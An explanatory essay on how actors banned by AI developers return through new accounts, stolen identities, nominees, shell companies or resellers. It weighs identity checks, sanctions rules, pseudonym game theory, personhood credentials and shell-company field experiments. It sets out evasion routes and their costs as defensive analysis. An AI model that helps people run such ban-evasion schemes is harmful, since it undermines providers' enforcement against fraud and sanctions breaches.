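# How banned actors return under new identities, and what identity checks can do about it for frontier AI

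## What a ban attaches to and how a banned actor returns

Developers of powerful AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, sell access to those models over the internet. Customers open accounts and send requests to a model that runs on computers the developer owns or rents. The developer can therefore close the account of someone who uses the model for fraud, decline business from whole countries, and turn away firms under government sanctions. A banned actor can then try to return to the same kind of service under a different identity, and such a return is called re-entry. The banned actor is the person or group that a developer or government means to exclude, as distinct from the account or company that the ban names. Banks, company registers and transport regulators dealt with re-entry long before AI developers did, and much of what is known about it comes from them.

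In a hypothetical case, a developer finds that Marlow Data, a six-person firm, has been using the developer's model to write fraudulent emails, and closes the firm's account. A month later, someone opens an account in the name of Tarn Software, with a new email domain, payment card and director. Five of the six people from Marlow now work at Tarn, in the same office and for the same clients.

The developer most directly banned a login, meaning an email address and a password, which anyone can replace in a few minutes. The login was linked to a payment card, and the developer may also have recognised a device, meaning the laptop, browser or network address from which the requests came. Marlow Data was a legal person, an entity such as a company that can hold accounts and sign contracts in its own name. Its director was a natural person, a human being with one face and one date of birth. But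 the developer really wanted to be rid of the six people working together. A group like that has no passport or registration number, and it can lose a member, as Marlow's did, and remain the same group for every purpose the developer cares about.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acts at several of these layers. Its help page *Safeguards warnings and appeal* describes users whose own accounts are in good standing while an organisation they belong to is on hold. For customers who connect their own software to Claude, Anthropic ties warnings to conduct across the customer's whole account. Its *Usage Policy* also forbids users to get round a ban with a new or existing account, or to give access to a banned "person or entity". The contract therefore covers people and legal entities, but in practice a developer can refuse only what it recognises, which means logins, cards and devices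 unless somebody has checked a passport.

### When a new customer is the same actor

Tarn is Marlow under another name because nearly everything carried over: the people, the office and equipment, the clients, and the purpose of sending fraudulent email. Real cases are often less clear. Suppose a Marlow engineer who had no part in the fraud leaves and starts an honest business making scheduling software for dentists. A developer that only compares records would block the engineer if the name, laptop and home address matched its old records, even though the banned actor has not returned. The same developer would miss Marlow's owners if they paid a stranger to register a company and open an account, and secretly controlled both, because no name, card or device would match.

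Some regulators have written tests for recognising a banned firm that returns under a new identity. When the US government debars a contractor, it bars the firm from federal contracts. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *9.403 Definitions* (2026), one sign of common control is a business organised after the debarment with the same or similar management, ownership or principal employees. That describes Tarn well. It might also describe the engineer's business, if the engineer was senior enough at Marlow to count as a principal employee.

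The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) regulates US truck and bus companies. Its *§386.73 Operations out of service and record consolidation proceedings (reincarnated carriers)* (2024) allows officials to order a carrier to stop operating if it took a new identity to escape an order, a penalty or a bad record. Officials look for "substantial continuity" between two firms, such that one is merely a continuation of the other, and may weigh thirteen factors. These include the new firm's purpose, the price it paid for the old firm's assets, the dates on which one closed and the other opened, and shared owners, managers, addresses, vehicles, insurance policies, drivers and customers.

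Purpose was the factor people argued about. FMCSA's *Amendment to Agency Rules of Practice* (2012) responds to a trade body for explosives makers, which had pointed out that some of its members run several fleets under common ownership. Such a member might meet factors three to thirteen without evading anything. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, wanted the agency to drop purpose and judge by results, because intent is hard to prove. The American Trucking Associations wanted purpose to weigh more than any other factor. FMCSA rejected both proposals, keeping purpose as a factor but giving no factor a fixed weight. It promised to test a carrier's stated reasons against all the other evidence.

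That protects the honest fleet owner, but it takes a lot of work, because somebody has to read the asset sales, the insurance records and the payroll. An AI developer deciding whether to accept a cheap monthly subscription will not do that, and holds few such records anyway. The underlying idea of control still applies, though. A new account counts as the banned customer's if the people the developer meant to exclude decide what it does. By that standard, the engineer counts as a new customer and the stranger's company counts as Marlow.

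### Five routes back

The simplest way for a banned person to return is to open a new account with another email address, and perhaps another card or laptop. This changes the login, and sometimes the payment and device layers, but not the layers behind them. It works wherever the provider does not ask who the customer is.

If the provider does ask for an identity, the banned person can present a false or stolen one. The provider's records then name either an invented person or a real one who doesn't know their identity was used.

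A nominee is a real person who knowingly lends a name or identity document to an account or company that someone else controls. This also replaces the natural person on record, but here the document is genuine and the face matches it, because the nominee can sit in front of the camera. Lending an existing account to a banned friend has much the same effect. The Caribbean Financial Action Task Force (CFATF), a regional body against money laundering, calls whoever gives the instructions the nominator. According to CFATF's *Nominee Arrangements* (2024), a nominee director is never the beneficial owner, which is the human being who ultimately owns or controls a company, regardless of whose name is on the papers.

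Tarn used a new company, which replaces the legal person. The new company may be a shell company, which has no substantive business of its own but can still hold accounts and assets. Or it may be a phoenix company, which carries on the business of a failed or penalised company and leaves the debts or the record behind. Government agencies have tried to count phoenix companies.

Finally, the banned actor can buy access from a reseller, an intermediary that holds accounts with an AI or cloud provider and sells their use to others, with or without the provider's permission. Every layer the provider can see, from the login to the legal person, then belongs to the reseller. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes resellers of this kind and reports about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

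People combine these routes. A reseller can run its accounts under stolen names, and a new company is far more useful with a nominee director, because otherwise the old director's name would appear on its papers.

### The four parts of know your customer

Know your customer (KYC), which developed in banking, is the duty to identify customers, verify who they are, screen them against lists and watch how they behave afterwards. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) was an early proposal to extend this duty to firms that rent out computing power for AI.

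Identification means collecting claims about who the customer is, such as a name, a date of birth, an address, a document number and, for a company, the names of the people behind it. Verification means checking those claims against proof, usually a government document and a live photograph. Screening means comparing the resulting names with lists of people the provider is forbidden to serve or does not want to serve, such as a government's list or the provider's own record of past bans. Monitoring means watching what the customer does once the account is open.

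US law treats customer due diligence and sanctions screening separately. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) lists four core due diligence requirements in *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule*. A bank must identify and verify its customers, identify and verify the beneficial owners of companies, understand the nature and purpose of each customer relationship, and monitor that relationship. Sanctions screening falls under the rules of the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), whose *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* describes it as one of a firm's internal controls. FinCEN's requirement to understand purpose helps against re-entry because a bank that knows what a customer said it would do can notice when the customer does something else.

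| Route back | What usually stays the same | Part of KYC best placed to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| New account | The natural person | Screening against past bans |
| False or stolen identity | The face at the camera | Verification |
| Nominee | Whoever gives the instructions, and their habits of use | Monitoring |
| New company | Owners, staff and clients | Identification of beneficial owners, followed by screening |
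| Reseller | What the end user asks the model to do | Monitoring, or checks by the reseller on its own customers |

Screening new customers against past bans works only if the developer knew whom it was banning. If it never learned the names of Marlow's staff, its list has only an email address and a card number for Marlow, and Marlow's director could return with a genuine passport and pass every check. A developer that starts verifying customers today therefore gains little protection against people it banned before it collected names.

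Beneficial ownership rules have gaps too, even in banking, where they are old and detailed. FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026) define a beneficial owner as anyone who holds 25% or more of a company, directly or indirectly, plus one individual with significant responsibility for running it. Indirect holdings are added together, so in FinCEN's worked example a woman with 20% through one company and 16⅔% through another counts as a beneficial owner with 36⅔%, while two people with 16⅔% each do not count. If the five people from Marlow own Tarn equally, each has 20%, and the bank only needs to learn the name of whoever manages the firm, who could be the new director.

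FinCEN does not accept a nominee in place of the real owner. But it requires the company to name the real owner, and lets the bank rely on the answer unless the bank has reason to doubt it. The person opening the account can give the answer, and the bank can verify an absent owner from a photocopied identity document. Since February 2026, banks have been allowed to check owners only when a company opens its first account with them, when facts cast doubt on the earlier information, or when their own risk procedures call for it. That change would not help Tarn, which is a new legal person and so a new customer, but a nominee with a plausible story would. FinCEN's rule covers banks, brokers and similar firms but not AI developers, who can set stricter requirements or none at all.

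### Bans, country restrictions and sanctions

Three kinds of exclusion turn up in the evidence, and they differ in who imposes them and in who pays when they fail.

A provider's own ban is based on contract. The provider decides that a customer broke its terms, and its staff enforce the decision. At Anthropic, the Safeguards Team can warn users or slow, limit or end their access, and it also hears appeals. A user who evades a ban risks another one.

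A country restriction is also the provider's own rule, but it applies to people who need not have done anything wrong. RTÉ names China, Russia, North Korea and Iran among the countries whose companies Anthropic does not serve, and OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China either, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). A restriction based only on location is easy to get round through a foreign subsidiary. Anthropic acknowledged in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that companies from restricted regions had kept using its services this way. It therefore extended the restriction to any company controlled from such a region, wherever the company operates, including companies more than 50% owned by firms headquartered there. To enforce this, Anthropic has to know who owns its customers, which a passport check on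 the person opening the account will not reveal. A firm that gets in this way for the first time is not a returning banned actor, but it uses the same routes and the same checks apply.

A sanction has the force of law. When OFAC designates a person or company as blocked, US persons must freeze any of its property that they hold and stop dealing with it. OFAC (2015) defines US persons as all citizens and permanent residents wherever they are, everyone within the United States, and all companies incorporated there, including their foreign branches. American AI developers are therefore bound just as banks are. Any company in which blocked persons together own 50% or more is also blocked, even if it appears on no list. Reducing that stake below 50% or changing the company's name is not enough to end the block. OFAC's *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) gives an example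 nearly identical to Tarn: a company under sanctions for drug trafficking reincorporated under a different name, with new nominal owners, and carried on as before. OFAC looks at practical and economic realities and treats such a transfer as void. It lists warning signs, such as a sale to a relative or a transfer close to the date of the sanction, but says none is decisive. It also says that it does not seek to disturb good-faith dealings in property that the blocked person has really given up.

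The penalties fall on whoever deals with the blocked person. In June 2025 OFAC fined GVA Capital, a San Francisco investment firm, $215,988,868 for knowingly managing a sanctioned Russian's money through his nephew and for failing to comply with a subpoena. Written assurances are a weak defence. *The 50% Rule Is Dead; Long Live the 50% Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, describes an $11,485,352 settlement by IPI Partners, a private equity firm. IPI had legal advice and written statements that its investor was not under sanctions, but its executives knew where the money came from. The risk of such penalties gives a seller a reason to find out who is behind an account, which a provider enforcing only its own terms lacks.

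### Questions for the evidence

A provider can count the banned actors it catches returning, but its figures leave out successful returns, which matter most, because these look like ordinary new customers. A new login is nearly free, while setting up a company with a willing nominee takes money and some organising. An identity check deters people only if it makes returning take more money and effort than access is worth to them. Checks might turn away thousands of careless individuals without stopping any organised groups.

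Anthropic's *Platform Security Web Archive* reports 1.1 million banned accounts, 36,000 appeals and 1,500 overturned bans for July to December 2024. About 4% of appeals succeeded, or roughly one for every 700 bans. These figures don't show how many bans were mistaken, because most banned users never appealed. An operator of throwaway accounts has no reason to appeal. An innocent user may not bother either, because opening a second account is quicker, but doing so breaks the rule against evading bans.

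## What theory predicts when new identities are cheap

In the 1990s, some members of online forums and auction sites escaped bad reputations by simply returning under new names. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) shows that when people can change names this easily, members have to treat all newcomers with suspicion, including honest ones, and no rule of conduct eliminates the resulting harm.

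### Why honest newcomers pay

The model is a repeated game. In each period the players pair off at random, and each pair plays a prisoner's dilemma. If both cooperate, each earns 1. If only one cheats, the cheat earns 2 and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, both earn nothing. Some players leave after each period and newcomers take their places. Anyone can look up how a player has acted under a given name, but nobody can see who is behind it, so a player who takes a new name looks exactly like a newcomer.

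When names are permanent, cooperation is easy to sustain. Players cooperate with everyone except those who cheated in the last period, whom they cheat in return, so a cheater gains 1 now and loses 2 later. If players can change names for free, this strategy fails, because a cheater can appear at the next pairing as a newcomer. In theory, players could still sustain cooperation by agreeing that everyone will cheat forever after a single act of cheating. But in a large population someone cheats by mistake in almost every period, and one mistake would end all cooperation.

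A sturdier convention is paying dues, in which newcomers become veterans by cooperating even though veterans cheat them part of the time. Veterans need to cheat newcomers just often enough that nobody gains by cheating and starting over as a newcomer. If a tenth of the players leave each period, Friedman and Resnick's formula has veterans cheating newcomers about 58% of the time. A player who cheats when the convention calls for cooperation gains 1, but has a 90% chance of still being around next period, as a newcomer. In a period when veterans cheat newcomers, a newcomer does worse than a veteran by 1.9 on average. The difference is 2 if the partner is a veteran, and 1 if the partner is another newcomer, whom a veteran could have cheated. Multiplying 0.9 by 0.58 by 1.9 gives an expected loss of about 1, which cancels the gain.

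Each time a veteran cheats a newcomer, the two earn a total of 1 instead of 2. The population therefore loses about 5% of the payoff from full cooperation, or 11% if a fifth of the players leave each period. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population where people make occasional mistakes, no other equilibrium does noticeably better. Veterans must always be enough better off than newcomers that nobody wants to start over under a new identity, and the least wasteful way to create that gap is to move value from newcomers to veterans.

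People impose such dues in practice. At the time of the paper, eBay sellers might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear but ship to a known buyer at once, and when two people traded game cards, the one without a reputation had to send a card first. An AI developer could do something similar by giving new accounts low usage limits. This would be more wasteful than the dues in the game, since nobody receives what the newcomer gives up. Unlike the players, a developer can also close an account outright, but the ban applies only to that name, and the developer knows no more than the players do about who is behind the next one.

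Researchers who study file-sharing networks call it whitewashing when a user takes files without offering any, leaves, and rejoins with a clean record. In *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms*, Feldman and Chuang set whitewashers against tit-for-tat players, who cooperate with strangers and afterwards copy whatever their partner did last. Whitewashers earned 5 a round from tit-for-tat players, who earned only 3 from each other, so whitewashing spread. Players who checked shared records could beat the whitewashers only if they helped strangers less than half the time, and sometimes not even then.

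The harm done by penalizing newcomers depends on how many people are new. According to *Free-riding and whitewashing in peer-to-peer systems* (Feldman, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2006), a penalty on everyone who joins works in many scenarios and does serious damage only when turnover is high. This is a problem for a fast-growing service, where a large share of customers are new and most of the new ones are honest.

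An AI developer could tighten the limits on new accounts only after a wave of abusive sign-ups. In *Robust Incentive Techniques for Peer-to-Peer Networks* (2004), Feldman, Lai and colleagues simulated a file-sharing network whose members treated strangers according to how recent strangers had behaved. Whitewashing almost disappeared in the simulation, with no entry fee and no central issuer of names. But honest people who joined just after a wave of abuse would still face the tighter limits. Friedman and Resnick had considered dues that rise and fall with recent cheating, and found that they save little in a large population, where someone is nearly always cheating.

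### Entry fees and one name per person

An entry fee is simpler, since anyone who sheds a name has to pay again, but the same fee burdens some people more than others. In Friedman and Resnick's example, wealthy players feel a fee at a hundredth of its face value, so it must exceed 100 to outweigh the 1 they gain by cheating. A poor player, who stays for ten periods on average, gets at most about 10 from the game and will not pay that much. The best available fee often shuts out some honest people and still fails to deter the richest cheats.

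As a remedy, they proposed a once-in-a-lifetime identifier, a single name per person that the holder cannot replace. It need not reveal who the holder is. They explain the method with envelopes and carbon paper. A woman writes her new name on a letter, seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper, and signs the outside with her real signature. An intermediary checks that she has never asked for a name before and signs the envelope without opening it. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the letter, which she can now show to anyone as proof that her new name is her only one. The intermediary knows that she has a name but not what it is. Cryptographers call the digital version a blind signature.

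Players can still use ordinary names, but others then assume the worst of them, so everyone prefers permanent ones. Newcomers no longer have to accept poor treatment until they earn trust, and cooperation returns to almost its full level. Someone still has to decide which activities each permanent name covers. One name for all online auctions would let buyers see a seller's bad record at any of them, but it would also link the seller's sales of sex toys to their sales of children's toys.

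The scheme depends on an intermediary that can tell one person from another. A year later, Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* showed that a large network needs such an intermediary to prevent Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many. Without one, the only direct way to check that two strangers are distinct is to set them a task too big for one party, such as solving two hard puzzles at once. But an attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest member can pass as ten members. And unless everyone takes the test at the same moment, the attacker can reuse the same equipment to pass it under any number of names. Having members vouch for newcomers doesn't solve the problem either, because if three members are enough to admit a new one, three dishonest members can admit as many invented ones as they like.

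Online services usually check customers one at a time, as they arrive. If a developer asked each new customer for a $100 deposit and returned it the next day, an attacker could use the same $100 to open any number of accounts, one after another. If the developer instead kept each deposit until the account closed, every open account would tie up another $100, which would limit a poor attacker but not a rich one.

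A developer can get around Douceur's result by relying on someone else's records, as most checks do. A phone number depends on a phone company, a card on a bank, and a passport on a government. The check is then only as good as the issuer's limit on how many it gives each person. Douceur warned that the issuer's practice can also change for unrelated reasons. For example, one storage network told its members apart by their internet addresses, and a proposed privacy feature would have made it much easier to get many such addresses.

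### When returning pays

A banned actor who thinks about money can estimate whether to come back. Let *v* be what an account is worth to the actor per day, after subscription fees, and *L* the number of days it is likely to last before the provider closes it. Let *p* be the price of obtaining it, including any forged document or payment to a helper, and *F* the expected punishment, which is the size of a penalty multiplied by the chance of suffering it. Returning pays as long as

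*v* × *L* > *p* + *F*.

The account repays its cost after (*p* + *F*) / *v* days. Suppose it costs $30 to obtain (*p*) and is worth $200 a month, or about $6.67 a day (*v*). If the only punishment is another ban, *F* is zero, because *L* already includes the loss of the account, and the account repays its cost in about 4.5 days. If the provider usually takes ten days to notice, the actor gets about $67 of use for $30 and will come back. To make this unprofitable, the provider has to close accounts in under 4.5 days on average or raise the price of obtaining one above $67.

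The table varies one thing at a time. All the figures are illustrative, and they assume that value rises in proportion to use.

| Illustrative case | Value per day | Price plus expected punishment | Days to repay the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $6.67 | $30 | 4.5 |
| Verification raises the price to $200 | $6.67 | $200 | 30 |
| A 1% chance of a $5,000 penalty | $6.67 | $80 | 12 |
| New accounts get a quarter of normal use | $1.67 | $30 | 18 |
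| The actor uses up a month's allowance in two days | $100 | $30 | 0.3 |

Low limits on new accounts are more effective here than a small chance of a large fine, and they work even against people no court can reach. Like the dues Friedman and Resnick describe, they also burden honest newcomers. Without such limits, an actor in a hurry can recover the cost of a new identity in about seven hours, so the provider would have to detect the actor almost at once.

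Feldman and Chuang find a similar threshold in their game. If there is a 90% chance of another round, tit-for-tat players hold out against whitewashers once a new identity costs more than about 2.2 points, only slightly more than the 2 extra points a whitewasher earns per round. This low price is enough because an honest player buys only one identity, while a whitewasher buys one every round.

Verification can work better than a fee because it can burden banned customers more than honest ones. An honest customer shows a passport they already own, which takes a few minutes. A banned customer whose passport is on the provider's list has to buy a forgery or pay somebody else to sit in front of the camera. This difference exists only if the provider recorded the identities of the customers it banned.

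Nobody has a good figure for *p*. *The Price of Forgery* (Porobov, 2026) proposes judging each method of verifying people by the dollar price of an identity that would get past it, arguing that only a market can supply an objective measure. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig et al., 2024) cites an estimate that puts the underground trade in account registrations at $4.8 million to $128.1 million a year. The top of that range is more than 25 times the bottom, so the estimate is a poor guide to the price of a single account.

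The calculation also assumes that the actor wants steady use. Someone who needs a single dangerous answer needs the account only for an afternoon, and may be willing to pay far more than $30 or $200 for it. A higher price does little to deter such a person, and closing the account the next day doesn't help because they already have the answer.

### When people are scarce

An operator who runs many accounts faces a second limit, the number of real people available to verify them. Suppose a reseller wants to keep 100 accounts running for a year, and the provider closes each one after ten days on average. The reseller will need 3,650 accounts. At the illustrative $30 each, they cost about $110,000 and bring in about $240,000, so the business survives. But if each person can verify only one account, and a ban applies to the person, the reseller also has to find 3,650 people. If each person can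 verify three accounts in total, and the provider closes only the offending one, about 1,200 people are enough. A provider can impose this kind of limit by restricting how many accounts one identity document can verify.

A reseller who needs 3,650 people instead of 3,650 email addresses has to recruit them, pay them and trust them not to talk. Adler and colleagues argue that a strict limit also raises the price of a credential, because someone with only one gives up more by selling it. This applies only to people who want to use the service themselves, since someone who has never wanted an AI account loses nothing by being banned from one.

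Friedman and Resnick recognized that someone might collect names by using other people's identities, but they expected most people to be very reluctant to lend theirs. The best evidence against this expectation comes from Idena, a blockchain network that paid its members rewards and tried to give each person exactly one account. Members proved they were human in tests that everyone took at the same time (Porcelli 2026, *Clear Human Web*), which met Douceur's requirement that nobody be able to take the test twice.

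Idena's tests kept out bots, but they didn't stop one person from controlling many accounts. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) follows Idena from its launch in August 2019 to a crisis in May 2022. Hidden pools of members formed quickly. Some were cooperative, but most belonged to "puppeteers", who ran the members' accounts and at best paid them to keep proving that they were unique. Ohlhaver and colleagues found that three entities controlled about 19% of the accounts and took about 24% of the rewards. The tests could not show whether a real person was acting on someone else's instructions.

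Idena had only a few thousand members in 2022, and an account there earned money just by existing, which made renting unusually attractive. An account with an AI developer earns nothing until somebody uses it, but resellers have customers waiting, so they can afford to pay rent. If enough people are willing to rent out their identities, resellers are limited by price rather than by the number of people, and *p* becomes whatever a willing stranger charges for an hour's trouble. At $50, again an illustrative figure, the account repays its cost in seven and a half days. The stranger can then rent out the same identity for use with another AI developer that has not banned it.

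### Personhood credentials

Adler and colleagues, who included researchers at OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities, updated the one-name remedy with personhood credentials. A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a real person who has not already received one from the same issuer. The issuer, which might be a government or a private organization, could check a passport or tax number, scan part of the person's body, or rely on existing holders to vouch for others.

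The issuer keeps a public list of keys, which are long strings of digits, and lets each person add exactly one. Each public key has a matching private key that only the user knows. To open an account, the user sends the provider a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the user holds the private key for some key on the list without revealing which one. The user also sends a nullifier, a code computed from the private key and the name of the service. The same private key always produces the same code at a given service and unrelated codes at other services. When the provider bans an account, it keeps the code and can refuse anyone who presents it again.

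The provider learns that a real person is present and whether their credential has been used there before, but not the person's name, nationality or employer. The issuer does not learn where the person uses the credential. This is much more private than sending a photograph of a passport to every website, but it leaves the provider unable to screen its customers against a sanctions list or find out which country they belong to. The credential also does not show who works with whom. The six people at Marlow Data would hold six valid credentials, and if the developer had banned only the one used to open Marlow's account, the other five people could open accounts for Tarn with their own.

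It is hard to decide how many organizations should issue credentials. A single issuer makes a ban hard to escape, but anyone it rejects is shut out of every service that requires a credential. Adler and colleagues cite a figure of about 850 million people without an official identity document, and a hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents. An issuer could also secretly make extra credentials for its own use. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) had already objected that schemes built on legal identity expose people to exclusion, theft and coercion. It explored "pseudonym parties", where people show they are real by attending in person.

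Adler and colleagues prefer several issuers, each limited to one credential per person. But if a provider accepts credentials from three issuers, a determined person can hold three accounts, and so can return twice after a ban. When *Personhood Credentials* (2025) asked prospective users, some wanted one trusted issuer, such as the government, while others wanted several that could monitor each other.

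Idena showed that people can undermine a credential system by transferring their credentials. If lending a credential is easy, "authentication farms" may appear, where people pass the check and hand the account to a bot. Adler and colleagues suggest making credentials expire quickly or having holders prove again that they are the original owner. Both measures make renting harder, but Idena's members also had to keep proving themselves, and the puppeteers paid them to do it. Expiry can also help a banned user, because if the renewed credential uses a new key, the nullifier changes and no longer matches the provider's old code.

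If the credential never changes, a ban may last for life. Adler and colleagues concede that such enforcement would also catch harmless users who broke a rule by accident, and they ask services to make their rules easy to find. Friedman and Resnick's model suggests a better safeguard, which is to keep punishments short. Their players also make mistakes, and under the rule that works so well with permanent names, they punish a cheat for one period and then forgive. A community with permanent names can be this lenient because offenders cannot escape punishment by taking a new name, and it does not have to be harsh to strangers, as it would if new names were easy to get. A developer that could recognise everyone who returned would have less need for permanent bans, at least for minor offences.

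Two years on, Porcelli still describes personhood credentials as a concept without a deployment, though *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) has begun to give them a rigorous mathematical basis. The largest related system is World, which scans people's irises and reports about 18 million verified people, compared with 6 million sign-ups in July 2024. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, co-founded the company behind World.

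Porcelli would build on the digital identity wallets that every EU member state has to offer its residents. Each wallet holds identity data that must be unique within the member state. An issuer would check those data once and give the user a limited number of blind-signed tokens, and the user would spend one at each website. This requires no iris scanner or new register of people. But the tokens carry no persistent identifier, so a website cannot recognize a user it has banned. Recognizing banned users would require a separate pseudonym for each site, which Porcelli includes in an ideal version that nobody can yet deploy. The limit on tokens per person also depends on a cap that the wallets still lack, on how many pseudonyms one person can use with the issuer.

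All these schemes count people, but a banned actor can also return as a company. One person can own several companies, and a new company has no bad record. For this route, *p* is the cost of forming a company and finding someone to sign for it, plus the cost of satisfying any bank or provider that asks who owns it.

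## Field experiments on shell companies and bank accounts

Corporate service providers form and sell companies for clients. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, requires governments to be able to trace every company to its beneficial owner. More than 180 countries have committed to its standards. Often nobody but the provider can record who the owner is, so the standard works only if providers ask their customers for identification.

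Three political scientists, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, posed as customers and wrote to thousands of firms that set up companies, to test whether the firms would ask for proof of identity. They ran this project, Global Shell Games, in 2010–11 and repeated it with colleagues in 2020–21. In a related experiment, they formed real companies and asked banks around the world for accounts.

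### Posing as customers

Many countries, including the United States, let anyone sell companies, so no complete list of providers exists. The researchers searched Google for "company formation", "business law" and similar terms for every country and found 3,773 providers. Of these, 1,785 were American, 444 were in other OECD countries (which are mostly rich), 505 in offshore financial centres, and 1,039 in developing countries.

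The customers were 21 invented consultants. All wanted a company to limit their liability, pay less tax and keep their business confidential, the reasons providers hear most often. Nearly all asked what the company would cost and which identity documents the provider would need. *Global Shell Games*, by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, reproduces an email from "Lennart Andersson" of Sweden, with deliberate mistakes in English. The researchers used proxy servers to make the emails appear to come from Europe and East Asia. They sent a reminder to any provider that had not replied after a week, and if a reply did not mention documents, they asked about them directly. They wrote to each provider as two different customers, at least three months apart, so that it would not notice the test.

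The researchers wrote several versions of the email and assigned them to providers at random, so a large difference in the replies must come from the email and not from the kind of provider that received it. In the baseline version the customer came from one of eight small, rich countries with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. In the corruption version he came from a country such as Uzbekistan or Equatorial Guinea and advised on government procurement. In the terrorism version he was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen and worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. Other versions kept the baseline customer but mentioned the international rules, warned of penalties or offered extra money for confidentiality.

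Two people coded every reply separately, and a senior researcher settled disagreements. A provider counted as compliant if it required a certified copy of a government-issued photo ID, partly compliant if it asked for weaker identification, such as an ordinary scan of a passport, and non-compliant if it would form the company without any identification. The other two outcomes were refusal and no reply.

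### What the providers offered

*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports 7,146 approaches to providers in the first round. Providers ignored 4,365 of them, refused 747, asked for some kind of identification in 1,418 cases, and offered a company without asking for any in 616. Those 616 offers were 22% of the replies and, by the researchers' figures, 8.7% of all approaches. (The project's 2012 report gives 7,466 approaches and the same 22%.) Of the replies, 48% fell short of demanding certified documents.

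The 22% describes how providers behave once they reply to a foreign customer. The 8.7% is more useful to a banned actor estimating how many emails to send. The two percentages are far apart in the United States, where providers ignored 2,336 of 2,996 approaches, probably because many serve only local customers. Of the 660 that replied, 274 offered a company without identification and only 62 asked for any. The 274 offers are more than 40% of replies but only 9% of approaches, slightly above the worldwide 8.7%.

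The researchers compare places by their "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of providers a customer would have to approach to get one offer of an untraceable company. It is 1 divided by the share of approaches that produce such an offer, so a share of 5% gives a count of 20. A lower count means untraceable companies are easier to get. The count was about 25 for offshore centres and 12 for developing countries. For rich countries, it was about 10 in the 2022 paper and 7.8 in the 2012 report. No provider in Jersey, the Cayman Islands or the Bahamas offered an untraceable company, while Britain, Australia and Canada ranked near the bottom.

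This reverses the usual picture of tax havens. Findley and colleagues attribute it to enforcement, noting that several countries that regulate providers had near-perfect records. They also argue that checking customers cannot be very expensive, since poor countries did it better than rich ones.

A country's laws are a weak guide to what its providers do. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) compared the behaviour of 1,639 providers with the FATF's ratings of their countries. Ratings for the rule on beneficial owners explained less than 4% of the variation in providers' behaviour, and ratings for two related rules explained almost none. The 2022 paper found a closer relationship with a broader index of financial regulation, but that index still explained only 17% of the variation between jurisdictions. A developer that accepted a company's papers because the company's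 home country has strict laws would often misjudge the provider that formed it.

### Risky customers and extra money

Under international guidance, providers should take a "risk-based approach", checking risky customers more thoroughly than safe ones. Zimmerman's *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies* tabulates how often providers answered each version of the email with an offer that required no identification.

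| Version of the email | International sample | United States sample |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline customer | 8.7% | 11.1% |
| Corruption risk | 8.9% | 10.1% |
| Terrorism risk | 5.4% | 5.8% |
| Mentions the FATF's rules | 9.0% | 9.8% |
| Warns of penalties under the FATF's rules | 7.6% | not tested |
| Mentions enforcement by the US tax authority | not tested | 7.6% |
| Offers to pay extra | 6.0% | not tested |

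Only the terrorism version and the mention of the tax authority had a statistically significant effect. Customers with obvious signs of corruption were as likely to get an untraceable company as Norwegian customers were.

Some providers reacted to the corruption risk, but this made little difference to the customer. In the international sample, the share of approaches that got no reply rose from 45% to 54%, and the share of providers asking for certified documents fell from 19% to 15%. Refusals and requests for weaker identification also became less common. It seems that the providers deterred by the risk were mostly those who would have checked or refused the customer anyway, while the careless ones kept making offers.

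The effect of offering extra money is harder to interpret. It reduced the share of providers asking for certified documents from 19% to 14%, and Findley and colleagues conclude that a significant proportion of providers can be bribed. But providers were no more likely to offer their services without identification. The share that did not reply rose by five percentage points, about as much as the share asking for certified documents fell, which suggests that some careful providers found the offer suspicious and did not answer.

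Mentioning the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, cut offers of untraceable companies by about a third. Zimmerman describes this as increased compliance, but more of the American providers didn't reply, and only 14 of 553 asked for identification of any kind, compared with 16 of 829 in the baseline group.

*Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014) reports that citing international law had no significant effect overall. Many providers seem not to know the rules. In a later survey cited by Allred and colleagues, about 70% were unaware of the global standards. But if ignorance were the main problem, an email explaining the rules should have helped overall. It did help markedly in tax havens, perhaps because a regulator there might enforce the rules.

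### Silence and offers on paper

A provider might ignore an email out of caution, because it never deals with foreigners, or because nobody reads the inbox. To help distinguish these explanations, the team sent a follow-up under another name to providers that had never answered, asking only whether they were still in business and helping customers. About 91% of the international providers and 92% of the American ones ignored that as well. Caution evidently didn't explain most of the silence, although some of the providers that answered the follow-up may have been avoiding a suspicious customer.

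The researchers did not buy any companies in this project. Once a provider stated its requirements, they thanked it and wrote that their needs had been met. Some providers that asked for no identification by email might have asked for a passport at payment, so the number of companies available without identification could be lower than the number of offers.

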